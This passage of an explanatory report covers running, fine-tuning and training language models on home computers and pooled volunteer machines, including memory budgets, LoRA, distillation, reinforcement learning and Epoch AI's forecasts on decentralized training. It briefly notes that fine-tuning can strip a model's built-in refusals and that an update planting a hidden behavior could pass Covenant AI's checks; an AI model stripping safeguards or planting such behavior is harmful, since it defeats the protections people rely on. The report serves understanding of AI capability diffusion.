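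Lambert thinks people who explain Chinese progress by distillation overlook reinforcement learning. Current methods need large numbers of practice environments, such as a software project with automatic tests that check the model's changes. He reports that leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and that companies following them, often in China, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. If he is right, closed companies could not stop rivals from catching up just by preventing them from collecting a model's output.

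Larger open models help because they can serve as teachers for distillation, and because those with a mixture-of-experts design run at a reasonable speed on machines with a lot of memory. The laptop series jumped from 14 to 33 with gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been growing at a rate comparable to that of closed frontier models. Gaming cards also helped, since the increase from 24 to 32 GB of memory raised the model size limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters.

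### Wider access and a higher frontier

Progress that improves home models usually improves frontier models as well. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model of training, *p* = *f*(*i*), where *p* is performance and *i* is the money spent on computing power. *f* combines how much computation a dollar buys with how much performance developers get from that computation. Both improve over time, so the same spending yields better performance.

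As *f* rises, reaching a given performance costs less, so more people can afford it. This is the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same spending also buys better performance, which is the performance effect. A company with a billion dollars benefits from cheaper computation and better methods just as a hobbyist with a thousand dollars does, so by the time the hobbyist reaches last year's frontier, the company has moved past it.

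Suppose performance rises by one step with each tenfold increase in effective computation. A company that spends a million times as much as a hobbyist is then six steps ahead. If efficiency improves tenfold, both gain one step and the company's lead stays at six. If the company also spends ten times as much as before, it gains two steps and its lead grows to seven.

Pilz and colleagues argue that frontier companies have been extending their lead. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. Leading companies also keep more of their methods secret than they used to, so smaller developers benefit from them later or not at all.

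Frontier models' lead over home models shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Computers have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task gains almost nothing and everyone else can catch up. Many chat requests may be close to such a ceiling, which would explain why home models do so much better on them than on engineering problems.

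### A constant lag with a growing gap

A lag in months measures how long home users wait for an ability that frontier models already have. The difference in ability at any moment also depends on how fast frontier models improve. Suppose the longest task that frontier models can complete doubles every four months, and home models stay one year behind. When frontier models can complete a task that takes a person eight hours, home models can complete one that takes an hour. A year later, home models can complete eight-hour tasks and frontier models can complete 64-hour tasks. The lag is still twelve months, but the difference has grown from seven hours to 56.

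Whether the lag in time or the difference in ability matters more depends on the harm. If a dangerous act requires a fixed level of skill, home models will reach that level after the lag has passed, however far the frontier has advanced by then, so the lag is the time available to prepare. Pilz and colleagues expect companies with the most computing power to discover dangerous abilities first, and they want governments to use the interval to build defenses. The difference in ability matters more in a contest, such as when defenders with frontier models try to find security flaws before attackers with home models do. A general lag is only a rough guide, since the lag for a particular skill such as hacking can be shorter or longer.

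### What happens to the lag if companies stop publishing

Home users are only months behind the frontier because companies with data centers publish the weights of their models. They would be many years behind if they used only models they could train themselves, as Pilz and colleagues assume in their simple model. Pilz and colleagues treat published weights as a separate route by which abilities spread.

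Companies can stop publishing the weights of new models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's own service. By October, Meta had published Muse Spark Open. Alibaba gives away many of its smaller Qwen models but offered the largest Qwen3 model only as a paid service.

If every company stopped publishing model weights, people could still improve their existing models with better software and fine-tuning. Without those improvements, the lag would grow by about one month every month while the frontier kept advancing. Small models would also lose their strongest published teacher models.

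Such a complete stop would require many developers to agree. The home-sized models in Epoch AI's 2025 data came from more than a dozen organizations in the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. A single company that kept publishing strong small models could supply every home user, and the lag would then depend on how far that company trailed the frontier.

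## Fine-tuning and training on a single home machine

Changing a downloaded model takes training, which needs several times as much memory as inference.

### Where the memory goes

To run a model, a card must hold the parameters and the cache. To train it, the card must also hold the gradient and usually two running averages for each parameter. Adam, the most common training method, uses an average of recent gradients and an average of their squares to compute each update. Software often stores these averages at 32 bits. With the parameters and gradients at 16 bits, the total is 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 12 bytes per parameter, six times the 2 bytes that inference needs. The small Llama would take up 96 GB instead of 16 GB.

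Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) estimate in *QLoRA* that ordinary fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter Llama takes more than 780 GB of memory, or 12 bytes per parameter. Training also has to store the activations from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. Gradient checkpointing saves only some of them and recalculates the rest, which adds at most about one more forward pass of computation.

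### Low-rank adaptation

Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each matrix *W* as it is and learns a correction to add to it:

*W′* = *W* + *γBA*

Here *B* is tall and thin, *A* is short and wide, and *γ* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* is 4,096 × 8 and *A* is 8 × 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as *r* × (inputs + outputs), where *r* is the rank, compared with inputs × outputs for the full matrix. The product *BA* is as large as *W*, but each of its rows is a weighted sum of the same eight rows of *A*, which limits the kinds of change it can make.

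*B* starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only *A* and *B*, so the card needs gradients and running averages for those numbers alone. For each matrix, ordinary training does one round of calculation in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. LoRA skips the backward round that produces the gradient for *W*, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that it therefore uses slightly more than two thirds of the FLOPs of ordinary training.

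When Microsoft researchers introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021), it cut the number of trained parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 but the memory needed for training only by a factor of three. The frozen parameters still had to be kept in memory, and at 16 bits they made up nearly all of what was still used.

### The memory sum for one model

Dettmers and colleagues developed QLoRA, a quantized form of LoRA that shrinks the frozen parameters by storing them at 4 bits. Training can't simply adjust 4-bit parameters, because most corrections are much smaller than the gap between neighboring 4-bit values and would be lost in rounding. QLoRA instead applies the corrections to the adapters (the *A* and *B* matrices), which stay at 16 bits.

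The team also designed a 4-bit format to suit the way parameters are distributed. Most parameters are close to zero, so the format places more of its 16 values there. Another technique quantizes the scale factors, which saves about 3 GB on a model with 65 billion parameters. If processing a long text briefly takes more memory than the card has, the software moves the running averages to the computer's main memory until there is room again.

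Dettmers and colleagues measured the main items for a 7-billion-parameter Llama, and the rest of this table follows from the 12-byte rule:

| Item | All parameters, 16 bits | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | 14 GB | 5.05 GB |
| Adapters | none | 0.03 GB |
| Gradients and running averages | 70 GB | about 0.1 GB |
| Gradients of activations, one text, with checkpointing | small | 0.02 GB |
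| Total | about 84 GB | about 5.2 GB |

Real fine-tuning jobs process several texts at once, which takes more memory. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of models for finance, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on four texts at a time and measured memory use of 30.9 GB with the model at 16 bits and 8.3 GB at 4 bits. A 12 GB graphics card can do the 4-bit job, and about 40% of the machines in the Steam survey have at least that much video memory. An 8 GB card could probably do it with one text at a time.

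Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 33-billion-parameter model on a single 24 GB card in less than 12 hours. In *FinLoRA*, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama took 42.8 GB of memory, too much for any gaming card. It would fit in a Mac with 64 GB, though Macs are slow at the arithmetic that training requires.

### What fine-tuning teaches well and badly

When GPT-4 judged paired answers, the 33-billion-parameter chatbot, Guanaco, scored 992 on a chess-style rating scale and ChatGPT scored 966. GPT-4 itself scored 1,348, which means it would win about 89% of its comparisons with Guanaco. Training on 9,000 examples also produced a better chatbot than training on 450,000. Dettmers and colleagues did not trust the chatbot benchmarks of the time, so the near tie with ChatGPT may reflect style more than ability.

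Thinking Machines ran a more careful comparison in 2025. It fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using LoRA with ranks from 1 to 512, and compared them with copies in which it adjusted every parameter. On small and medium sets of instructions or worked reasoning, LoRA learned just as well, provided the adapters covered the blocks that hold most of the parameters. Many earlier users had left those blocks out. The company sells fine-tuning as a service, but mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* independently found the same for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and small amounts of data.

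LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning when the training data exceed the adapters' capacity. Thinking Machines cites research in which models stored about two bits per parameter, and estimates that text contains around one bit per token that the model can't already predict. A rank-8 adapter on the small Llama has about 24 million parameters, so it could memorize some 48 million tokens. At rank 256 the figure is about 1.4 billion, less than a ten-thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens in the original training. Learning something useful takes less capacity than memorizing text word for word, and Thinking Machines leaves open exactly how much it takes. But the gap is so wide that a home user can teach a model a format, a tone or a narrow skill far more easily than a large new body of knowledge.

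Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's built-in refusals.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning at home

Distillation suits home hardware because the large teacher model doesn't have to run there. Some collections of worked solutions by strong models are free to download. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) cites a project called s1, in which training on only 1,000 worked examples improved the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model. If each example had 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with LoRA would take about 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. An RTX 4090 sustaining 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a bit under a third of its 16-bit peak, would finish in less than two hours.

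Reinforcement learning takes more computation because the model has to write many attempts at every problem. A common method, GRPO, compares the attempts at each problem with one another. Suppose a model makes six attempts and one succeeds, earning a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the successful attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.17) ÷ 0.37, or about +2.2, and each failure gets about −0.4. Training then makes the successful answer more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all six attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

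Each attempt therefore supplies very little information, roughly one bit by Thinking Machines' estimate, and even a rank-1 adapter can store that much. In its tests on math problems, LoRA matched full training at every rank. Wang and colleagues combined LoRA with a GRPO-style method in *Tina*, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. They used two L40S cards, which are data-center cards with the same chip as the RTX 4090 and twice the memory. Training the best version cost about $8 at a rental price of $1 per card-hour, and testing it cost another dollar. At home, eight card-hours would use less than a dollar of electricity.

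That model solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, up from 7 before training, though the six-problem gain comes from a small sample. The $9 covers only the best of several saved versions, and producing and testing all of them cost $31. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training mostly taught the model to format its reasoning better, without adding much to its knowledge.

Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four RTX 3090s, gaming cards from 2020, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times in a row. Earlier projects had used up to 3,072 attempts per update, but the four cards allowed only 144. With so few, most groups of attempts included none that found the evidence, and models trained by existing methods stopped searching almost entirely.

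Han and colleagues put one of four expert solutions into each early group of attempts, gave partial credit for finding some of the evidence, and restarted the best failed attempt from its last useful search. With these changes, the model gave exactly the right answer to 22.6% of questions, compared with 11.9% for the best rival method on the same budget. On the four tests with comparable figures, it averaged about the same as a rival method that used twenty times as many attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model did not fit on the cards, so the team trained it on eight workstation cards with 48 GB each.

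Reinforcement learning may not always be worth the trouble. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), the reinforcement learning method GRPO took between 15.5 and 27.1 hours on one H100 and raised a model's score on 500 GSM8K problems from 88.0% to about 93%. The simpler method of training the model on its own correct answers reached 91% to 92%. The difference between the methods is close to what chance could produce with 500 problems. Based on the two cards' relative speeds, the GRPO runs would take two to three and a half days on an RTX 4090, if they fit in its memory.

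Large reinforcement learning runs are out of reach for a single home machine. DeepSeek used 5.3 million attempts to train R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1. If each attempt were 5,000 tokens long, a gaming card generating 2,000 tokens per second across many problems at once would take about five months to produce that many, and the model would have to be small enough to fit on the card.

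### Training from scratch

At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, one card does about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any other training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026.

| Training run | Total FLOP | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| Match GPT-2 by the best method of March 2026 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 40 hours |
| Small Llama 3 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 230 years |
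| GPT-4 (public estimates) | about 10²⁵ | 3,200 years |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 158,000 years |

Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 figure is based on public statements by xAI that are often vague. Even if the figure is off by a factor of ten, the run would still take at least 16,000 years. Newer frontier models may have taken more computation, but their developers have not published the totals.

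A year of computing, about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, is enough to train a small model with about 5 billion parameters. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb that a developer should use about 20 training tokens per parameter, so training a model with *N* parameters takes 6 × 20 × *N*² FLOP. At 12 bytes each, 5 billion parameters would need 60 GB of memory. An RTX 5090 has room for only about 2.5 billion, so memory is the tighter limit.

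*Puro-2B* (2026) describes models of about 2 billion parameters trained from scratch on RTX 5090s. One matched Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B for about $4,400, and the best approached Qwen2.5-1.5B for about $6,900, counting only the cost of the graphics cards' time. Both Alibaba models were released in 2024. At 50 cents per card-hour, the cheaper run would have taken a single card about a year, and the other about 19 months.

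Individuals have trained language models on a smaller scale. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (2025), Thomas trained a basic language model on one RTX 3090. For *nanochat-d24* (2026), an enthusiast trained a 1.38-billion-parameter model on one RTX 5090, from raw text through reinforcement learning. It scored 36% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 16.5% on GSM8K. ObjectGraph's *Training Your Own ChatGPT on DGX Spark* describes a 560-million-parameter model that took 11 days to train on Nvidia's small desktop, compared with four hours on eight H100s.

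### The falling cost of GPT-2

The last two projects used nanochat, a free program by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders. It trains a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's best model of 2019, on a combined score from 22 tests. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's original run used 32 of Google's chips for a week and cost about $43,000 (quoted in Willison, 2026). In January 2026, nanochat matched GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for about $73. The latest record on RepoPilot, from March 14, 2026, is 1.65 hours on the same hardware, or about $40 at the same rental price. The blog of Apidog, a software company, gives $48.

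A related contest uses the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. According to METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI abilities, contestants cut its training time on eight H100s from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. A single gaming card with a third of an H100's speed would take a little over half an hour. METR cautions that methods that work on such a small model may not help with large ones, although the developers of Kimi K2, a large model, adopted an optimizer from the contest.

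Karpathy estimates that the cost of training GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. If the cost of matching Grok 4 fell as fast, it would reach the price of a year's computing on one gaming card in about 13 years. Part of the fall in GPT-2's cost came from cheaper hardware, however, and METR cites two analyses that put the gain from better methods alone at 1.6 to 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, it would take about 24 years before a card as fast as today's could match Grok 4 with a year of training. Frontier developers would benefit from the same methods in the meantime. Downloading a model is a much better way to get a strong one at home. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has more than ten times as many parameters as a model that a household could train in a year.

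## Pooling home computers to train a model over the internet

One household can't train a strong model, but many households together have far more computing power. Decentralized training uses many separate machines, linked by ordinary internet connections, to train one model. The main obstacle is the slow speed of those connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second and calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, over such connections.

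DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. Each update normally requires the machines to exchange gradients, which contain one number for each of the model's 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per number, sending the gradients and receiving their average moves 43 trillion bits, which takes about 8 days at 60 megabits per second. All 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years, not counting computation. Keeping each exchange under ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

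### Exchanging less data, less often

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, cuts the number of exchanges. Every machine starts with the same copy of the model and trains alone on its own text for up to 500 batches. Then it subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends only the difference. The machines average these differences, use the average to update the shared copy, and repeat. With one exchange per 500 batches, the 5,000 years become ten. In the researchers' tests, the less frequent exchanges reduced the model's quality only slightly.

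The efficiency loss grows with the number of machines, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and averaging cancels some of what each one learned. Epoch AI cites tests in which going from one machine to eight was as bad as cutting computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 machines would need about six times the FLOP of a data center to train an equally good model.

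Compression reduces the amount of data sent in each exchange. Prime Intellect, an American startup, sent 8-bit numbers when it trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 in 2024, and a later version of DiLoCo used 4-bit numbers. In the DeepSeek example, 4-bit numbers would cut the ten years to about 15 months.

Machines can also send only the largest changes. SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), combines this with DiLoCo and very low precision. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the startup Covenant AI used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model. The software divides each matrix into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

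Throwing away 98% of the numbers would normally ruin an update. SparseLoCo keeps what it doesn't send in a running remainder *e*. If Δ is the latest change and *C* is the compression step, each round works like this:

*u* = Δ + 0.95*e*

send *C*(*u*), then set *e* = *u* − *C*(*u*)

A small change that points the same way in every round builds up in the remainder until it is large enough to send.

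Machines can also keep computing during the exchange. INTELLECT-1's machines trained for 38 minutes and then sat idle for seven or eight while they exchanged updates. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 refinement, divides the parameters into groups and exchanges one group at a time in the background. The drawback is that the machines train with slightly outdated parameters.

Epoch AI estimates that 4-bit numbers and sparse updates would have let Prime Intellect train a model eight times as large as INTELLECT-1 over the same connections, and that exchanging updates in the background would have doubled the size again. With 20 training tokens per parameter, computation rises with the square of model size, so a model 16 times as large takes 256 times the FLOP. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, so the larger run would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is close to the public estimates for GPT-4 and about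 a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI still considers frontier-scale training over the internet likely to be feasible because developers have other techniques to try, though it says that many of these are untested at scale or in combination and that some will fail.

These methods don't let a gaming PC join, because every participant holds a complete copy of the model. At 12 bytes per parameter, training INTELLECT-1 takes about 120 gigabytes (GB) of memory per participant, and training Covenant-72B takes more than 860 GB.

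### Splitting the model between small cards

The alternative is to give each machine only a few of the model's layers, as when several Macs share a model too large for one. SWARM, a 2023 method, assigns the same layers to several machines, so that a batch of text can go to whichever one is free and a machine that drops out doesn't stop the run. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) reports that SWARM's developers trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters at about half the normal speed over connections of 200 megabits per second.

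Long founded Pluralis Research, which has taken this approach furthest. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, between May 14 and June 23, 2026. The company divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages. Between stages, the machines have to pass on the activations, 5,120 numbers for each of 4,096 tokens. At 32 bits per number, that is 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second, while a typical contributor's graphics card needed under 0.3 seconds for the arithmetic.

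Pluralis removed this bottleneck by designing the model so that every layer writes its output in the same small set of directions. About 51 numbers then determine all 5,120 in a layer's output, so the sender transmits only those 51 and the receiver rebuilds the full output exactly. A transfer that took three seconds now takes about 0.03.

Machines that hold the same layers also have to keep their copies in sync. Every 20 updates, they average 5% of their parameters in the background, so after 400 updates they have averaged all of them. For one layer, this reduces an exchange from 10 gigabits to half a gigabit.

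The run processed 500 billion tokens at about 170,000 per second. Per unit of computing speed, it trained 63% as fast as a cluster of H100s. The model's error stayed close to that of a reference run in a data center, which covered less than half as many updates. But the reference model had the same restriction on its layers, so the comparison doesn't measure the restriction's effect on error. Pluralis also stopped training after 60,000 of the 154,900 scheduled updates.

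Avraham and colleagues calculate that when models are split by layers, larger ones need less bandwidth for the same amount of computation. Doubling the number of values that represent each token doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the arithmetic within each stage. The advantage shrinks if the extra layers no longer fit on the participants' cards, because the developer then has to add stages and every batch makes more trips across the internet. Compression can't remove the delay on each trip. In the Pluralis run, machines with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, although they also tended to have slower cards. Bandwidth above the required minimum made no difference.

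### Reinforcement learning and pooled inference

Reinforcement learning suits slow connections much better, because most of the work is writing attempts at problems, and the machines that write them don't need to communicate with one another. A 5,000-token attempt is only about 20 kilobytes of text. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, these machines use a model that is a few updates old, often two to five, so they can keep writing while the new parameters download. For a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, that download is 64 GB, which takes about 17 minutes at 500 megabits per second.

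Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, starting from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. More than 800 machines generated the attempts, and a separate group calculated the updates. The company discarded problems on which all the attempts did equally well, since the model learns nothing from them. The machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those calculating updates.

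In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) cite tests in which Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They could not tell whether decentralization or a more general flaw in the method was the cause. Prime Intellect did the reinforcement learning for its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a data center. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, reinforcement learning may push more companies toward decentralized training, but Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, warned that "we don't understand" it as well as older methods.

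Home computers can also pool their memory to run a trained model. Petals, a program from 2022, lets volunteers each hold a few layers of a large open-weight model and passes every token through their machines in turn. Petals ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token per second. Each machine sends only about 30 kilobytes per token, so network delay matters far more than bandwidth. Ten graphics cards with 24 GB each could hold BLOOM at 8 bits per parameter. If each card were in a separate machine and each step between machines took 50 milliseconds, the delays alone would add half a second per token.

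Petals also requires users to trust strangers, because the operator of a machine that holds the first layers can recover much of what the user typed. Its main advantage has shrunk as smaller models have improved. A single PC with enough ordinary memory can now run a mixture-of-experts model larger than BLOOM at more than 20 tokens per second.

### Machines that drop out and participants who cheat

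Failures are common even in data centers. Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and each could stop thousands of chips until engineers or software restarted the job. Volunteers' machines leave much more often. In 40 days, machines joined the Pluralis-8B run 669 times and left 607 times. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) also lists firewalls and incompatible software as obstacles.

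Pluralis let machines join and leave without stopping the run. A new machine started with a slightly outdated copy of its layers, which could set the others back, so it first spent 400 updates receiving averages without contributing to them, then another 100 training on real text without its results being used. At about 50 seconds per update, this took nearly seven hours. A gaming PC lent for eight hours a night would spend most of the night catching up.

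A few unreliable machines do little harm. When Avraham and colleagues deliberately caused failures while training a smaller model, learning slowed markedly only when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each round of averaging, and it recovered after the faulty machines left. In the public run, a machine that failed two of three rounds automatically left the run.

Cheating is another problem, especially where participants earn money. Covenant AI rewards contributors through a blockchain, so someone might submit random numbers or copy another participant's update to collect the reward. Its checking program, Gauntlet, applies some of the submitted updates to a copy of the model and measures whether the model's errors on sample text fall. It also assigns each participant specific texts and penalizes an update that reduces errors more on other text than on the assigned text. It then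 rescales the updates so that a very large one can't dominate the average. On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round and the system used 17, so Lidin and colleagues kept spare machines running to replace any that failed or cheated. An update that lowers the error while also planting a hidden behavior could probably still pass these tests.

Pluralis relied more on central control. Its servers checked that each newcomer ran unmodified software and gave it a signed pass that expired unless renewed. Only the company's machines calculated the averages or held the first and last stages of the model. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" in the full sense because it required these machines. Epoch AI thinks engineers can solve the problems of trust and reliability, and considers bandwidth the more important technical problem.

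### Who owned the machines

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company spreads a run over several of its own data centers. In decentralized training, many parties contribute computers and no single party controls them all. Neither term implies that the computers are in homes.

Training runs split across large data centers can use connections that no household has. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, linked by 4,800 kilometers of new fiber-optic cable. The cable would carry 6 petabits per second, 100 million times a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the sites. Even a fast business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would be too slow for such a run, because in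 one second it could exchange the gradients of a model with only 560 million parameters.

The second kind has also mostly used data-center chips. The table lists the main runs. The FLOP totals for Consilience and Covenant-72B are calculated at six FLOP per parameter per token, and the MMLU scores for base models come from Lidin and colleagues.

| Run | Parameters | Total FLOP | Machines | Result |
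|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect, 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Data-center chips, up to 112 H100s | 33% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25% |
| INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect, 2025 | 32 billion | no estimate | More than 800 machines; the model needs 64 GB at 16 bits, so no single gaming card could hold it | Perhaps worse than the model it started from |
| Consilience, Nous Research, 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants; about 480 GB per copy, too much for a home computer | 24% on MMLU |
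| Node0, Pluralis, 2025 | 7.5 billion | no estimate | Volunteers' machines | Finished; exchanges before every update limited its speed |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI, 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Data-center chips, up to 20 participants with at least eight B200s each | 67% on MMLU, against 66% for Meta's Llama 2 of similar size |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | Gaming, workstation and data-center cards, plus Pluralis's own cloud machines | Error close to that of a data-center run |
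| Orion-100B, Macrocosmos, 2026 | 100 billion | unfinished | Data-center chips, 48 A100s | Claimed 65% of data-center speed |

Covenant-72B is the best model on the list, and it roughly matches one that Meta released in 2023. Its participants' internet connections may have been faster than reported. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, with each participant's downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. But a compressed update of this model is about 2 GB, and downloading 16 of them at that speed would take more than eight minutes. The figures fit if the limit was 500 megabytes per second, eight times as fast, a speed few home connections reach.

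In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called Consilience the largest distributed run of its kind so far and said it would now aim for performance. According to *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the company then trained the 36-billion-parameter Hermes 4.3 over the same network and released it together with a centrally trained version. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls Macrocosmos' run of that name the largest conducted over the open internet. Its 48 chips were in five American data centers, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, and it covered only an early part of training.

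Pluralis-8B comes closest to training on home computers. Avraham and colleagues describe the 330 contributed machines as mostly consumer hardware, and 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090, which are gaming cards. But by the last week, only about 40% of the contributed machines had one of these, and the L40S, a data-center card, had become the most common model. Half the machines had at least 504 GB of RAM and downloaded at more than 700 megabits per second. Gaming PCs usually have 16 or 32 GB of RAM, so many of the machines with gaming cards were probably rented servers.

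Pluralis's entry requirements would have excluded most households. A machine needed 24 GB of video memory, 80 GB of system memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. Pluralis also admitted no more than 60 outside machines at a time. It ran two stages alone, and these accounted for 30% of the pool's computing speed. If its 20 machines in the other stages were of about average speed, the company supplied roughly half the total.

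Volunteers have trained smaller models. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), one community used consumer hardware to finish a training run in 22 days. The same run would have taken more than three months on a server with eight V100s, Nvidia's data-center chips from 2017.

### Epoch AI's forecast and its two yardsticks

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4. The computation used in such runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that used in frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI concluded that they were unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because their organizers would struggle to assemble enough chips.

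The record for 2026 supports that conclusion. Twentyfold growth from Consilience would mean a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of the year, but Covenant-72B, the largest finished run in the table, used 4.8 × 10²³, less than twice as much as Consilience. One year is a short test, and a single large project could restore the trend.

Epoch AI judged how much further the networks could grow partly by comparing them with the volunteer project Folding@home, which peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2020. At that speed, 100 days of computing would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. Long gives the peak as only 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, perhaps because the project counted its operations in two ways. Kryś and colleagues caution against converting either number directly into AI computing power, because Folding@home's work is so different from AI work.

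Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak. Today's average gaming card does roughly 60 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the same number of cards would have a theoretical speed of 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The Pluralis run used about 24% of its pool's theoretical speed. At that rate, 280,000 modern cards would do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about one-fourteenth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Even this estimate assumes that all the cards have enough memory and that a system that admitted 60 outside machines could manage thousands of times as many. It also ignores the loss from adding more copies of the model.

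The second comparison is with the Bitcoin network, whose machines and buildings Epoch AI values at about $30 billion. That would pay for a gigawatt data center that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times as much as Grok 4. But Bitcoin mining happens mostly at industrial sites, on chips that can do nothing else, and Epoch AI took its cost per unit from a mining company's statement to its investors. The network is evidence of how much equipment people will buy when a protocol pays them, but very weak evidence of how much computing power gaming PCs could supply.

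Training a model over the internet is hard because the computers have to exchange gigabytes of data. Folding@home and Bitcoin mining avoid this problem because each Folding@home computer works on its own piece of a protein simulation and each Bitcoin miner makes its own guesses.

From these yardsticks, Epoch AI concluded that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000-fold, enough for runs with 50 to 5,000 times more computation. It thought the rapid growth could last three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three. The fastest network Epoch AI found was Covenant AI's, at an estimated 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Folding@home's peak is less than three times that, and a data center bought with Bitcoin's $30 billion would be about 400 times as fast. If Folding@home is the better guide to what volunteers will give, decentralized training has already done most of the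 growing it can do without faster cards.

Epoch AI's third comparison, with the world's stock of AI chips, leaves much more room for decentralized training. The largest data center held less than 2% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted, and many of the other chips may sit idle for long periods. A network that used those idle chips would be decentralized, but it would depend on data centers.

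### The decentralized companies' reply

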